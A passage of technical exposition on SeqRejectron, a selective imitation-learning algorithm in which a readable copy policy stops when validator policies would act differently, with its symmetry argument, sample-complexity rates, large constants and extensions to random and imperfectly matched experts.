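The algorithm, SeqRejectron, collects every policy in the class that matches all the recorded training actions. It picks one of these as the copy and a few others as validators. The copy runs until a validator would take a different action. Suppose each state consists of 100 yes/no answers, and answers x42 and x88 agreed throughout training. If the copy relies on x42 and a validator relies on x88, the copy stops at the first state in which the two answers differ.

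Using every matching policy as a validator would be safe, but the copy would stop far too often. A symmetry argument shows that a few are enough. Suppose K validators and one more policy, the challenger, are drawn at random from the same distribution over the matching policies. On any test run, the probability that the challenger disagrees with the copy strictly before all K validators do is at most 1/(K + 1). By the minimax theorem for two-player games, there is then a single random way of choosing validators that works against every challenger. The expert is one possible challenger, so the copy almost always stops before it would depart from what the expert does, and until then it incurs the same cost as the expert.

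For deterministic policies, with equal numbers n of training and test runs, both the stopping rate and the extra cost (as a share of the largest possible cost of a run) shrink as √(log |Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. This rate does not depend on the run length H. Applying PQ learning separately at every step would multiply the number of runs needed by H², which is an increase in data, separate from the quadratic growth of errors above.

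The constants are large. For three-question trees, 95% confidence, and a limit of 10% on both the stopping rate and the relative extra cost, one setting of the theorem's parameters requires about 212,000 training runs and 1.4 million test runs. The copy is still a tree that a person can read, but its stopping rule consists of up to 280 validators, which are also trees.

The theorem does not limit how often the copy stops in the test environment. Goel and colleagues bound the frequency of stops only when the two environments are close in total variation, and even then the copy's own actions can add to the stops. For policies that choose at random, a single disagreement is no longer informative, so the stopping rule adds up the differences between the action probabilities over the run. The number of training runs also has to grow faster for these policies, at least as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε²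 for deterministic policies.

Selective imitation suits an owner who cannot use the network to label the test states, either because only recordings of its behavior remain or because nobody can run it on those states.

Goel and colleagues also cover experts that no policy in the class matches exactly. Their guarantee weakens as the probability grows that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at any point in a run, taken in whichever environment makes this more likely. This weakening can be severe for a readable copy. If a tree differs from the network on 0.1% of steps, independently from step to step, it departs from the network at some point in 63% of runs of 1,000 steps.
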